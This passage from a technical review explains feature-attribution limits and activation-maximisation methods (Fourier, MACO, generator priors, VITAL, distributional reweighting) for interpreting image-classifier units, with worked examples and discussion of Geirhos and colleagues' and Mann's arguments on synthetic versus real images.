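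It also leaves several options open. If the model is linear, the attributions do reveal its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable, as it would be for models A and B. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often she needs to do this to find out whether a feature matters. Suppose that the score can't change faster than a rate $L$, that she is interested in changes of the feature up to $\delta$, and that an effect counts if it reaches $\varepsilon$. If she tries $n$ random values, her chance of detecting a real effect is at least

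$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and she never reports an effect that isn't there. If the fraction is 0.1, then 22 trials give her a 90% chance. The number grows very quickly when several features can change together, and a watermark of ten pixels needs about 20,000 trials in their example. For the robin classifier, a user who already suspects the feeder can just paint it out and look at the new score. A saliency map may still be useful for telling her what to paint out first.

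### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker and colleagues proved another limit, which applies to rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. When features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same if the model is retrained from a different random start, and put every pair of features in order. They checked the proof with the program Lean. Their work mostly concerns tables of data rather than images.

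When two features carry nearly the same information, a ranking of their importance can't be both faithful to the model and stable across training runs. One run may produce a model that relies more on the first feature, and another run a model that relies more on the second, so a faithful ranking has to put them in opposite orders for the two models. In a credit model, a person's income and debt-to-income ratio can be so closely related that each comes out as the most important factor in about half of the runs. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

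One proposal is to average the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. This is a sensible way to describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but a user usually wants to understand one particular model. If the training photographs always show a robin's breast and a feeder together, one trained classifier may rely mostly on the breast and another mostly on the feeder. The average would give the two features equal importance, which would be wrong for both classifiers.

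## Activation maximisation and the images it produces

Retrieved examples and saliency maps both start from a photograph, so they can only show features that appear in existing photographs. Activation maximisation avoids this limit by synthesising an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Most research on the method concerns which other constraints to place on the image, because optimising for activation alone rarely produces anything recognisable.

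### Following the gradient from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on an image $x$, they looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x).$$

The norm $\lVert x \rVert$ measures how strong the pixel values are overall, and $\rho$ was its average in the dataset. Without such a limit, the activation might keep rising as the same picture gained contrast. The procedure has five steps:

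1. Give every pixel a random value.
2. Run the network and calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial a / \partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm is $\rho$ again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises.

Activation maximisation uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

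For example, suppose a unit computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$ from an image of two pixels, with $\rho = 1$. The gradient is always $(3, 4)$. From $(1, 0)$, where the activation is 3, a step of size 0.1 leads to $(1.3, 0.4)$, and rescaling gives about $(0.96, 0.29)$, where the activation is 4.04. The next step raises it to 4.56. For a unit this simple, the image approaches a scaled copy of the weights, here $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives the maximum activation of 5. In deeper layers the gradient changes with the image, and the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

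Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or tiny patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The pattern made for a given unit also usually activated that unit much more than the others.

### Patterns that people can't recognise

In larger image classifiers, the same procedure usually produces something like coloured static. The network may give it a very high score for "bell pepper" even though no pepper is visible. An image for a typical classifier has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If the score has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each value, then moving every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increases the score raises it by about 15. A person would barely notice the change to the image. Adversarial examples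 rely on the same sensitivity to small changes across many values.

The network's design also contributes. *Feature Visualization* points out that many convolutional networks skip positions or pool neighbouring values between layers. This gives some pixels more influence than their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If the optimisation runs long enough, parts of what the unit normally responds to tend to appear as well, but fine-grained patterns dominate the image.

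Researchers therefore add constraints that favour images people can interpret. A common way is to maximise $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where the penalty $R$ is large for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Total variation, for instance, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another way is to alter the image directly after each gradient step. The method in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) starts from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, and after each step it shrinks all the values slightly, blurs the image a little and sets the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero.

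Blurring removes static because static consists of sharp changes from one pixel to the next. An edge is also a sharp change, so blurring would weaken the outline of a robin or the thin wires of a feeder too. If a unit responded only to fine stripes, a heavily blurred image might not show them at all.

Random movement avoids some of this damage. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or scales the image by a small random amount $\tau$, so that it maximises the average activation over many versions:

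$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,a(\tau(x))\,\big]$$

Noise that activates a unit only when it is exactly aligned with the pixel grid loses its effect when the image shifts by one pixel. A robin's breast remains recognisable after the shift, and edges still activate the unit as long as it responds to them in slightly different positions.

These methods are still used for newer kinds of unit. *SALVE* (2025) synthesises images for the entries of a sparse autoencoder, using random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and total variation.

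### Building the image from waves

Another remedy changes how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine. The Fourier transform, written $\mathcal{F}$, converts pixels into a list of these waves, and its inverse $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts them back. *Feature Visualization* adjusts the waves instead of the pixels and scales them to compensate for broad waves being much stronger than fine ones in natural images. It also separates the colours, since the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

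To see why scaling helps, write the strength of one wave as $c = wz$, where $w$ is its fixed scale and $z$ is the number the program adjusts. A plain gradient step changes $z$ by $\eta w\, \partial a/\partial c$, so it changes $c$ by

$$\Delta c = \eta\, w^2\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial c}.$$

If $w$ is inversely proportional to the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. Static then takes much longer to build up, but a fine pattern can still form if the gradient consistently points towards it.

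Working with waves in principle changes only the route to a maximum, not the maxima themselves, but the search stops long before it reaches one, so the route determines what people see. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images, shifting each image by up to 16 pixels, scaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and then shifting it again. The paper leaves open whether working with waves only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima.

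The method worked well on the networks of its time but much less well on later ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer to make images for every ImageNet class. These images contained far more fine detail than real photographs, a problem that had not occurred with older networks such as VGG.

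Comparing networks by their images is risky because the method used to produce the images can also affect them. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied a Fourier method to three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse. They attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. That may be right, but the transformer's images could also be more diffuse because the method lets in too much fine detail on transformers.

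### MACO changes only the phase

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues introduced, fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. With $r$ for the magnitudes and $\varphi$ for the phases, it solves

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

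The image therefore always has the same amount of fine and coarse detail as an average photograph, and the optimisation can only rearrange it. Fel and colleagues left the phase free because they consider it more important than amplitude for how people recognise objects. However, the title of one study they cite for this, by Guyader and colleagues, calls rapid scene recognition an "amplitude-based process", so the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. MACO needs only two random changes at each step, a little noise and a crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

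It also produces a transparency map with almost no extra computation. The program already has to calculate a gradient for every pixel, so it averages these gradients over the whole run and fades out the areas where the average is small. In Elgin's terms, the transparency is scaffolding, like the colours of a saliency map.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 people, using classes from three networks. They showed each photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and asked people to choose the version the network would favour for that class. For people who saw MACO images, the odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times those of people who saw no explanation. People who saw ordinary Fourier images did not do significantly better than that control group, and the transparency map made no significant difference.

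All the units in this test were classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". Someone who recognised a peacock in the MACO image could choose the photograph that showed more of the peacock. The result is good evidence that people can recognise what MACO images show, but weaker evidence that the images would help with a unit nobody has a name for.

Each constraint also lowers the activation the image can reach. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency map, the cropping and the noise one after another, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. A recognisable image is therefore usually not the input that activates the unit most strongly.

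### Who painted the beak?

A more powerful constraint is a second network that has learned to draw realistic images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code $h$, into an image. They left the pixels alone and adjusted the code:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[\, a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert \,\big]$$

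The search can only find images that the generator can produce. The results were far more realistic than earlier ones, with whole objects and natural colours.

A generator of this kind is a learned prior, which means that it contains information about what images are usually like. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe a method that makes its contribution explicit. At each step, the image changes in the direction of

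$$\epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x},$$

plus some noise. Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, and $p(x)$ is the prior's estimate of how common such an image is. Suppose the robin classifier responds only to a reddish patch. The first term is then zero for the pixels where a beak would go. The second term is not zero, because reddish patches of that shape usually belong to birds and birds have beaks. The finished image will show a beak, and a viewer can't tell that the classifier had nothing to do with it.

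In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesised for a lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass as well as to mowers. This reasoning works well for images made with weak constraints, but it is less convincing for their own method. They trained the generator on ImageNet, and if most of the mowers in its training images were on grass, it may add grass even if the unit does not respond to it.

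They tested how much the generator contributes by training three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 more made by altering the images in those classes. The altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurry images for the altered classes, even though none of these is natural.

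This shows that the prior doesn't override a strong feature that the network depends on. These networks had to use the alterations, since nothing else distinguished a shuffled goldfish from an ordinary one. The test provides little evidence about the opposite error, in which the generator adds a natural detail that the network doesn't use. To check for that, researchers would need to test whether beaks appear in the images generated for a network known not to use them.

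The generator also affects image quality. It had learned to reconstruct images from the activations of a network called CaffeNet, and it worked best when CaffeNet was also the network being studied. Images for GoogLeNet were worse, and those for ResNet were worse still. Poor images may therefore result from a mismatch between the generator and the network, although Nguyen and colleagues also suspected that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. They chose their settings by image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was.

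Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image activates the chosen neurons. This is convenient for units that respond to things people can name, but a prompt is a poor way to specify an exact curve or texture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends activation maximisation to features inside diffusion models. It starts from an image that the model produced while researchers steered it towards the feature, and some of that image's content could remain in the result.

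### VITAL matches real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image that produces about the same mix of activations as real photographs do, instead of one that maximises an activation. To visualise a class, it uses a random selection of photographs from that class. To visualise a unit inside the network, it uses the patches of real images that activate the unit most.

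For each channel in a few chosen layers, the program lists the activations at all positions in a photograph and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then averages these sorted lists over the photographs. The loss is the mean squared difference between this average and the sorted list for the new image, and the program changes the new image's pixels to reduce it. Because the lists are sorted, a channel's feature can appear anywhere in the image, but only about as often as it does in photographs.

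Suppose a channel has four positions and responds to robins' reddish breasts. In photographs its sorted activations average $(0, 0, 1, 5)$, because there is usually one robin. An image filled with breasts might give $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. This image would score highly if the aim were to maximise the channel's average activation, but in VITAL its loss is $(25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5$, so the program removes the extra breasts.

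Photographs also activate channels unrelated to the unit being explained. If birds often stand on grass, a channel for grass will be active in most of the photographs chosen for a beak unit. To keep the grass out, VITAL can multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, normally calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. The image then depends on the accuracy of the attribution method.

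Görgün and colleagues checked how often a network assigned a synthesised image to the intended class. They also gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | ResNet-50 chose the intended class | CLIP chose the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% |
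| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% |

(DeepInversion maximises the class score while also matching activation statistics.)

ResNet-50 assigned other classes to most of the images that Fourier methods and MACO had optimised for its own class scores. This can happen because a high score for one class doesn't prevent an even higher score for another. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of an image for "hartebeest" that also strongly activates the unit for "impala", a similar antelope. Maximising the softmax probability would penalise high scores for other classes, but *Feature Visualization* found that it produced worse images.

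The figure for MACO may also depend on how Görgün and colleagues ran it. In tests by Fel and colleagues, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a related network, ResNetV2. Those images were 512 pixels wide, while those in the VITAL comparison were 224, which may explain part of the gap. VITAL beat the Fourier method by a wide margin on all five networks that Görgün and colleagues tried, though its accuracy fell to 89.60% on one vision transformer.

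A success rate of 99.90% also doesn't show that VITAL's images reveal what the label depends on. VITAL copies activations from real photographs of the class, including activations in late layers, and the network already labels most of these photographs correctly. An image with nearly the same activations should therefore get the same label. If most robin photographs show a feeder that the classifier ignores, the channels that respond to feeders will still be active, and VITAL may draw a feeder. The relevance weighting could prevent this, but Görgün and colleagues treat it as optional for classes.

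They also asked 58 people to judge the images in three ways:

- Given the name of a class, people rated from 1 to 5 how well an image reflected it.
- Given real image patches that strongly activated an inner unit, they rated how well the synthesised image matched them.
- Given only a synthesised class image, they described it in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name.

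VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, the median similarity of its descriptions was more than 0.2 higher, and their fifth-percentile score was nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

The free descriptions are the best evidence, because nobody gave the participants the answer. The ratings mostly measure resemblance to real images, which VITAL optimises for. None of the three tasks asked people to predict what the network would do with a new image, though a multiple-choice study modelled on MACO's also favoured VITAL.

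### Cutting off, maximising and reweighting

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a way to compare these methods with retrieval. They start from the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, and a unit's activation, which they call its score, $s(x)$. They treat an explanation as a new distribution that should favour high scores without moving too far from $p$. The viewer sees a few images drawn from this new distribution.

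Retrieval with a threshold $m$ keeps the natural images whose score is above $m$ and discards the rest. Maximisation puts everything on the single image with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues prefer to reweight every image according to its score:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. When $\beta = 0$ this is the natural distribution, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches maximisation.

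Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Ordinary scenes have probability 0.899 and a score of 0, robins have probability 0.1 and a score of 2, and an odd pattern of reddish dots has probability 0.001 and a score of 6. For $\beta = 1$, the weights are

$$0.899 \times e^0 = 0.899, \qquad 0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.739, \qquad 0.001 \times e^6 \approx 0.403.$$

They add up to about 2.041, and dividing by this total gives the shares in the table.

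| Kind of image | Natural share | Score | Cut-off at 1 | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 89.9% | 0 | 0% | 44% | 1% | 0% |
| Robin | 10% | 2 | 99% | 36% | 3% | 0% |
| Odd pattern | 0.1% | 6 | 1% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

With a cut-off at 1, someone who looks at a few images will almost certainly conclude that the unit responds to robins, and miss that it also responds to red dots. With the maximum, she will see only red dots and may not realise that robins activate the unit at all. The result is also sensitive to the exact cut-off, because raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 would remove every robin and leave only the red dots.

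Reweighting has a mathematical justification. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Of all the distributions whose average score reaches a given level, $q_\beta$ has the smallest divergence from $p$. This follows because $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$ can't be negative. Writing it out gives

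$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z,$$

and $q_\beta$ itself turns this into an equality. In the example, the cut-off at 1 has an average score of 2.04 and a divergence of 2.29. Reweighting with $\beta \approx 1.03$ reaches the same average with a divergence of only 1.33.

But the average score is a weak requirement. At $\beta = 1$, 44% of the images are ordinary scenes to which the unit doesn't respond. A user who sees four images has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one ordinary scene, and can't tell from the pictures which ones the unit responds to. A larger $\beta$ solves this problem, but at $\beta = 2$ there are almost no robins left. Printing the score next to each image would help more.

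Retrieval also depends on what the dataset contains. A collection of 100 images has only a $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$ chance of including the odd pattern, and no reweighting can recover a pattern that isn't there. With 3,000 images the chance rises to 95%, so a dataset as large as ImageNet would almost certainly include it. The problem remains for patterns that are far rarer or that nobody has photographed.

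Maximising a penalised score $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)} e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, so the penalty acts as an implicit assumption about which images are common. A penalty on total variation, for example, amounts to assuming that most images are smooth. Even with an accurate prior, the most probable image can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. An image with the best value at every pixel may be just as extreme.

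Zhou and colleagues implemented the reweighting with a diffusion model as $p$, adding the gradient of the unit's activation at each generation step. They compared the method with MACO and a prompt-based method on 100 units from DINOv3, a large vision model, after adjusting all three to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the prompt-based method. The raters' descriptions of the new method's images also agreed slightly more with one another.

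A diffusion model is good at drawing clear concepts, so raters may agree on one that isn't what the unit responds to. The choice of $p$ also brings back the problem of the beak. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior over natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

### What realism puts back

A synthesised image can leave out the pose, lighting and background that a photograph of a robin has to include. If a lawn has no effect on the unit, the gradient does not favour adding one, so a weakly constrained image might contain reddish patches and nothing else from the scene. For this reason, *Feature Visualization* holds that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what only accompanies it. Leaving out inert features is also one of Mann's criteria for an exemplar.

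However, a synthesised image can leave out too much, because optimisation usually shows only one of the things that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the program made several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. Rewarding differences can also introduce details, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the unit.

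An image also has to include some details that don't affect the activation. Reddish patches, for example, must have some number and arrangement, even if neither matters. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues mention images for "bell pepper" with pieces of pepper scattered across them. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or the pieces may be repeated because adding another is the easiest way to raise the score.

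Realistic methods resolve this by drawing one whole pepper, which people recognise more easily. Another reason to want realism comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which found that networks process maximising images largely along different paths from natural ones. But realistic images also include the whole object, its usual surroundings and its natural colours, whether or not the unit depends on them. If a classifier gives a high robin score to any reddish patch, a realistic image will probably show a robin, and someone buying the classifier won't learn that it doesn't need a bird. Fel and colleagues make a similar point about MACO. An image may have to differ statistically from natural photographs to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

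A user with access to the network can check details added to make an image realistic just as she would check details in a photograph. For instance, she can paint out the beak and see how the activation changes.

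## Whether a maximising image shows how a network treats real ones

People usually study maximising images to learn what a network does with photographs. A maximising image for "cat" and a clear photograph of a cat both get very high cat scores, but the network may reach those scores in different ways. Someone with access to a network can even change its maximising images almost at will while barely changing its answers to ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether maximising images also misrepresent how untampered networks treat ordinary photographs.

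### Following an image through the layers

If a network recognises cats partly through units for paws and ears, photographs of cats should activate those units, and so should a synthetic cat image that explains how the network recognises real cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, using images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose images that maximise class scores rather than intermediate units because it is clear what a class score should respond to.

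For each layer, they ranked the activations that an image produced from weakest to strongest, and calculated how well the rankings of two images correlated. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ the average between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. The similarity score is then

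$$\frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that synthetic cats resemble real cats as much as real cats resemble each other, and 0 means that they resemble real cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. If the three correlations in a layer were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the score would be 0.2.

Comparing every image with every other would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues used a sample of ten random classes, with ten synthetic images for each. The similarity score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a synthetic image with unusual edges or textures, but they expected a good one to match photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts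 of objects.

The rise at the end is less reassuring than it looks. The network calculates the cat score from the activations in its last hidden layer, so any image with a very high cat score must activate units there that count towards "cat", however the earlier layers processed it.

Ordinary unfamiliarity with synthetic images is not enough to explain the network's low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. However, synthetic images may be far stranger to the network than anything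 in either collection.

### How to read a low or a high score

A low score is good evidence that a synthetic image gets its class score from a different combination of activations than a photograph does. It is weaker evidence that the image shows the wrong features, because the correlation covers every activation in a layer, including those that have no effect on the cat score. Photographs of cats often also show sofas and carpets, and the units that respond to these make the photographs' activations more similar to each other. A synthetic image of only a cat's face would score lower because it lacks sofas and carpets, although Mann wants an exemplar to leave out inert features.

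The layout of the image also affects the similarity score. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values because it computes each channel at thousands of positions, and the comparison matches these values position by position. A photograph usually shows one cat, whereas a maximising image may have pieces of cat all over it. Researchers could separate these explanations by averaging each channel over its positions and comparing only the channels that affect the cat score. If the similarity were still near 0, it would be hard to defend the image as an explanation of how the network recognises cats.

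A high score can also mislead. Suppose the cows in the training photographs all stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass rather than the cows. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check even though the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues, who give this example, treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for an image to be reliable. They recommend using maximising images to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them. They also note that other networks might give different results.

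### Images that start from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a later method and puts it through a version of the check. The method starts from a real photograph $x_0$ and changes it to maximise

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert.$$

Here $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit or class score, $h$ gives the activations of an early layer, and $\tau$ applies the same random crop and noise to both images. The penalty allows changes to the image that strongly raise $a$ but discourages those that greatly alter the early-layer activations.

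Averaged over the layers, the resulting images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other. It may seem odd that an altered image could resemble real ones so closely, but a simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the whole class, with variance $s$, and an unrelated individual part, with variance $n$. Two photographs then have a correlation of $s/(s+n)$, while an image that has only the common part correlates with each photograph at

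$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+n}}.$$

If $s = n$, these correlations are 0.5 and about 0.71. A score above 1 may therefore mean only that an image is more typical of its class than most photographs. The common part would also include the grass under the cows.

The method is also likely to pass the check because it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from that photograph's activations. Without the penalty, the images came closer to ordinary maximising images. With a very strong penalty, they resembled photographs closely in the early layers but less so in the later ones. VITAL, the method by Görgün and colleagues that copies the activations of real photographs, should do well for much the same reason. Passing the check is weak evidence for a method that optimises for something so close to what the check measures.

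An altered photograph can also give a false impression of what the network detected in the original. For example, raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph added bus-like details, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. *Feature Accentuation* recommends using a saliency map of the original to hide changes in regions that contributed little to the score. The map has to be scaled across many photographs, because a map scaled to one photograph will highlight something even if the network detected no evidence in it.

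### Two units with the same extremes

Even if the network processes a maximising image just as it would a photograph, the image shows only the top of a unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues considered a viewer who knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and who wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ for a new image $x$. If she always guesses the midpoint between those two activations, she is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for every unit, even if she knows that the unit is part of a trained neural network or that its response is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as $x$ increases.

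Two hypothetical units respond to the redness of a robin's breast, $x$, which runs from 0 (no red) to 1 (the reddest possible).

| Redness $x$ | First unit, $x^{10}$ | Second unit, $1 - (1 - x)^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have the same maximising image, a breast of the deepest red, and the same minimising image, a breast with no red. But the first unit barely activates for anything but the deepest reds, while the second responds strongly to a faint tint. A viewer who has only the two images knows that redness matters, but can't tell whether a breast of medium redness will produce almost no activation or nearly the maximum.

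Knowing that a unit's response is convex helps only a little. A convex curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, which would rule out the second unit. But $x$ and $x^{100}$ are both convex and have the same extremes, and at $x = 0.97$ they equal 0.97 and about 0.05. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for convex functions, any rule will be wrong by at least a quarter of the range for some unit. The viewer can predict everything if the response is constant or is a straight line that depends on a single input. She can also do better than the midpoint if she knows that the response changes slowly enough.

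### Guarantees and ordinary success

Like the attribution theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, this one concerns the worst case. For any rule there is a possible unit on which it fails, but nobody knows how often training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants did better than chance at forward simulation after seeing maximising and minimising images. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a person who succeeds with one unit would fail with some other possible unit that has the same extremes. That is true, but her predictions can still be reliable in practice if trained networks rarely contain such a unit.

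Comparing two images is also easier than predicting an activation. Both robin units respond more to a redder breast, so a viewer who knows this can tell which of any two robins will activate either unit more, without knowing how strong the activations will be. The people in the experiment only had to compare pairs of photographs in which one produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

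If the theorem matters in practice, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using existing data on how well people could interpret each one. They optimised photographs for each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship. This is only slight evidence that the theorem explains why people have difficulty interpreting real units.

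### Photographs from the rest of the range

Top-activating photographs pass the layer-by-layer check because they are real images. Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem still extends to them, since two units can share their five or ten top images and respond very differently to images that are almost the same. Nine photographs are also only 0.018% of a collection of 50,000. Differences among them may help the viewer rule out irrelevant features, but they can't show where the response begins to fade.

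The photographs that produce a unit's lowest activation often add little information about it. Many units replace negative results with zero, so thousands of photographs may tie at zero without having anything else in common.

The viewer can learn much more from an example in the middle, provided that she also sees its activation. One photograph with $x = 0.5$ would be enough to distinguish the two robin units. If its activation is 0.001 and she knows that more red never lowers the response, she can conclude that no paler breast produces more than 0.001. A second photograph, with $x = 0.75$ and an activation of 0.056, would leave her uncertain only about the deepest reds. Real units depend on many features, so a few photographs can't determine their responses this precisely, but they can still show her that a guess based on the top images was wrong.

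Examples from the middle of a unit's activation range may also show a feature missing from those at the top. Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate images at increasing activations for one unit of a sparse autoencoder. At low activations, the images showed green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably conclude that the unit responds to tennis balls and overlook the courts. But this is a single case chosen as an illustration. Real photographs with similar activations would be better evidence, because the diffusion model may have added some of the scenery.

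Choosing photographs at random from everything above a threshold covers the range of activations poorly. Suppose the number of photographs falls tenfold each time the activation rises by 1. Then 90% of the photographs above any threshold are within 1 of it, and a viewer who sees a handful may not see any strong examples. It would be better to divide the range into bands, show a few photographs from each, and print beside each photograph its activation and its band's share of the collection.

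Photographs that activate a unit moderately are harder to interpret individually than those that activate it most. A photograph of a robin may produce a moderate activation because the breast is pale, small or half hidden behind a branch, or because the unit is responding to something else, such as a brick wall. A viewer can tell these causes apart more easily if she has already seen the top images and has a definite guess to test.

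## Real against synthetic images in tests with people

People usually form their first guess about a unit from the images that activate it most, which can be photographs or synthetic images. In experiments on single units, people usually learned more from photographs than from synthetic images, and never clearly less. Mann, however, argues that synthetic images are better for understanding a class.

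### The argument for maximising images

Mann's question is why a classifier assigns certain images to a class such as "robin". Her argument has five premises:

1. To understand this, people need examples of the features that the classifier typically relies on for that class.
2. Inert features make an example easy to misread, because a viewer may think that they matter.
3. Photographs contain many inert features, and nothing in a plain photograph marks them as inert.
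4. A saliency map marks the important regions of only one photograph, so it doesn't explain the class.
5. An image that maximises the class score has fewer inert features than a photograph, and it represents the whole class.

She concludes that maximising images suit this purpose better than photographs or saliency maps, and that they are already close to exemplars. She accepts that weakly constrained images are hard to relate to real objects, and that strong constraints reintroduce features that merely occur alongside the important ones.

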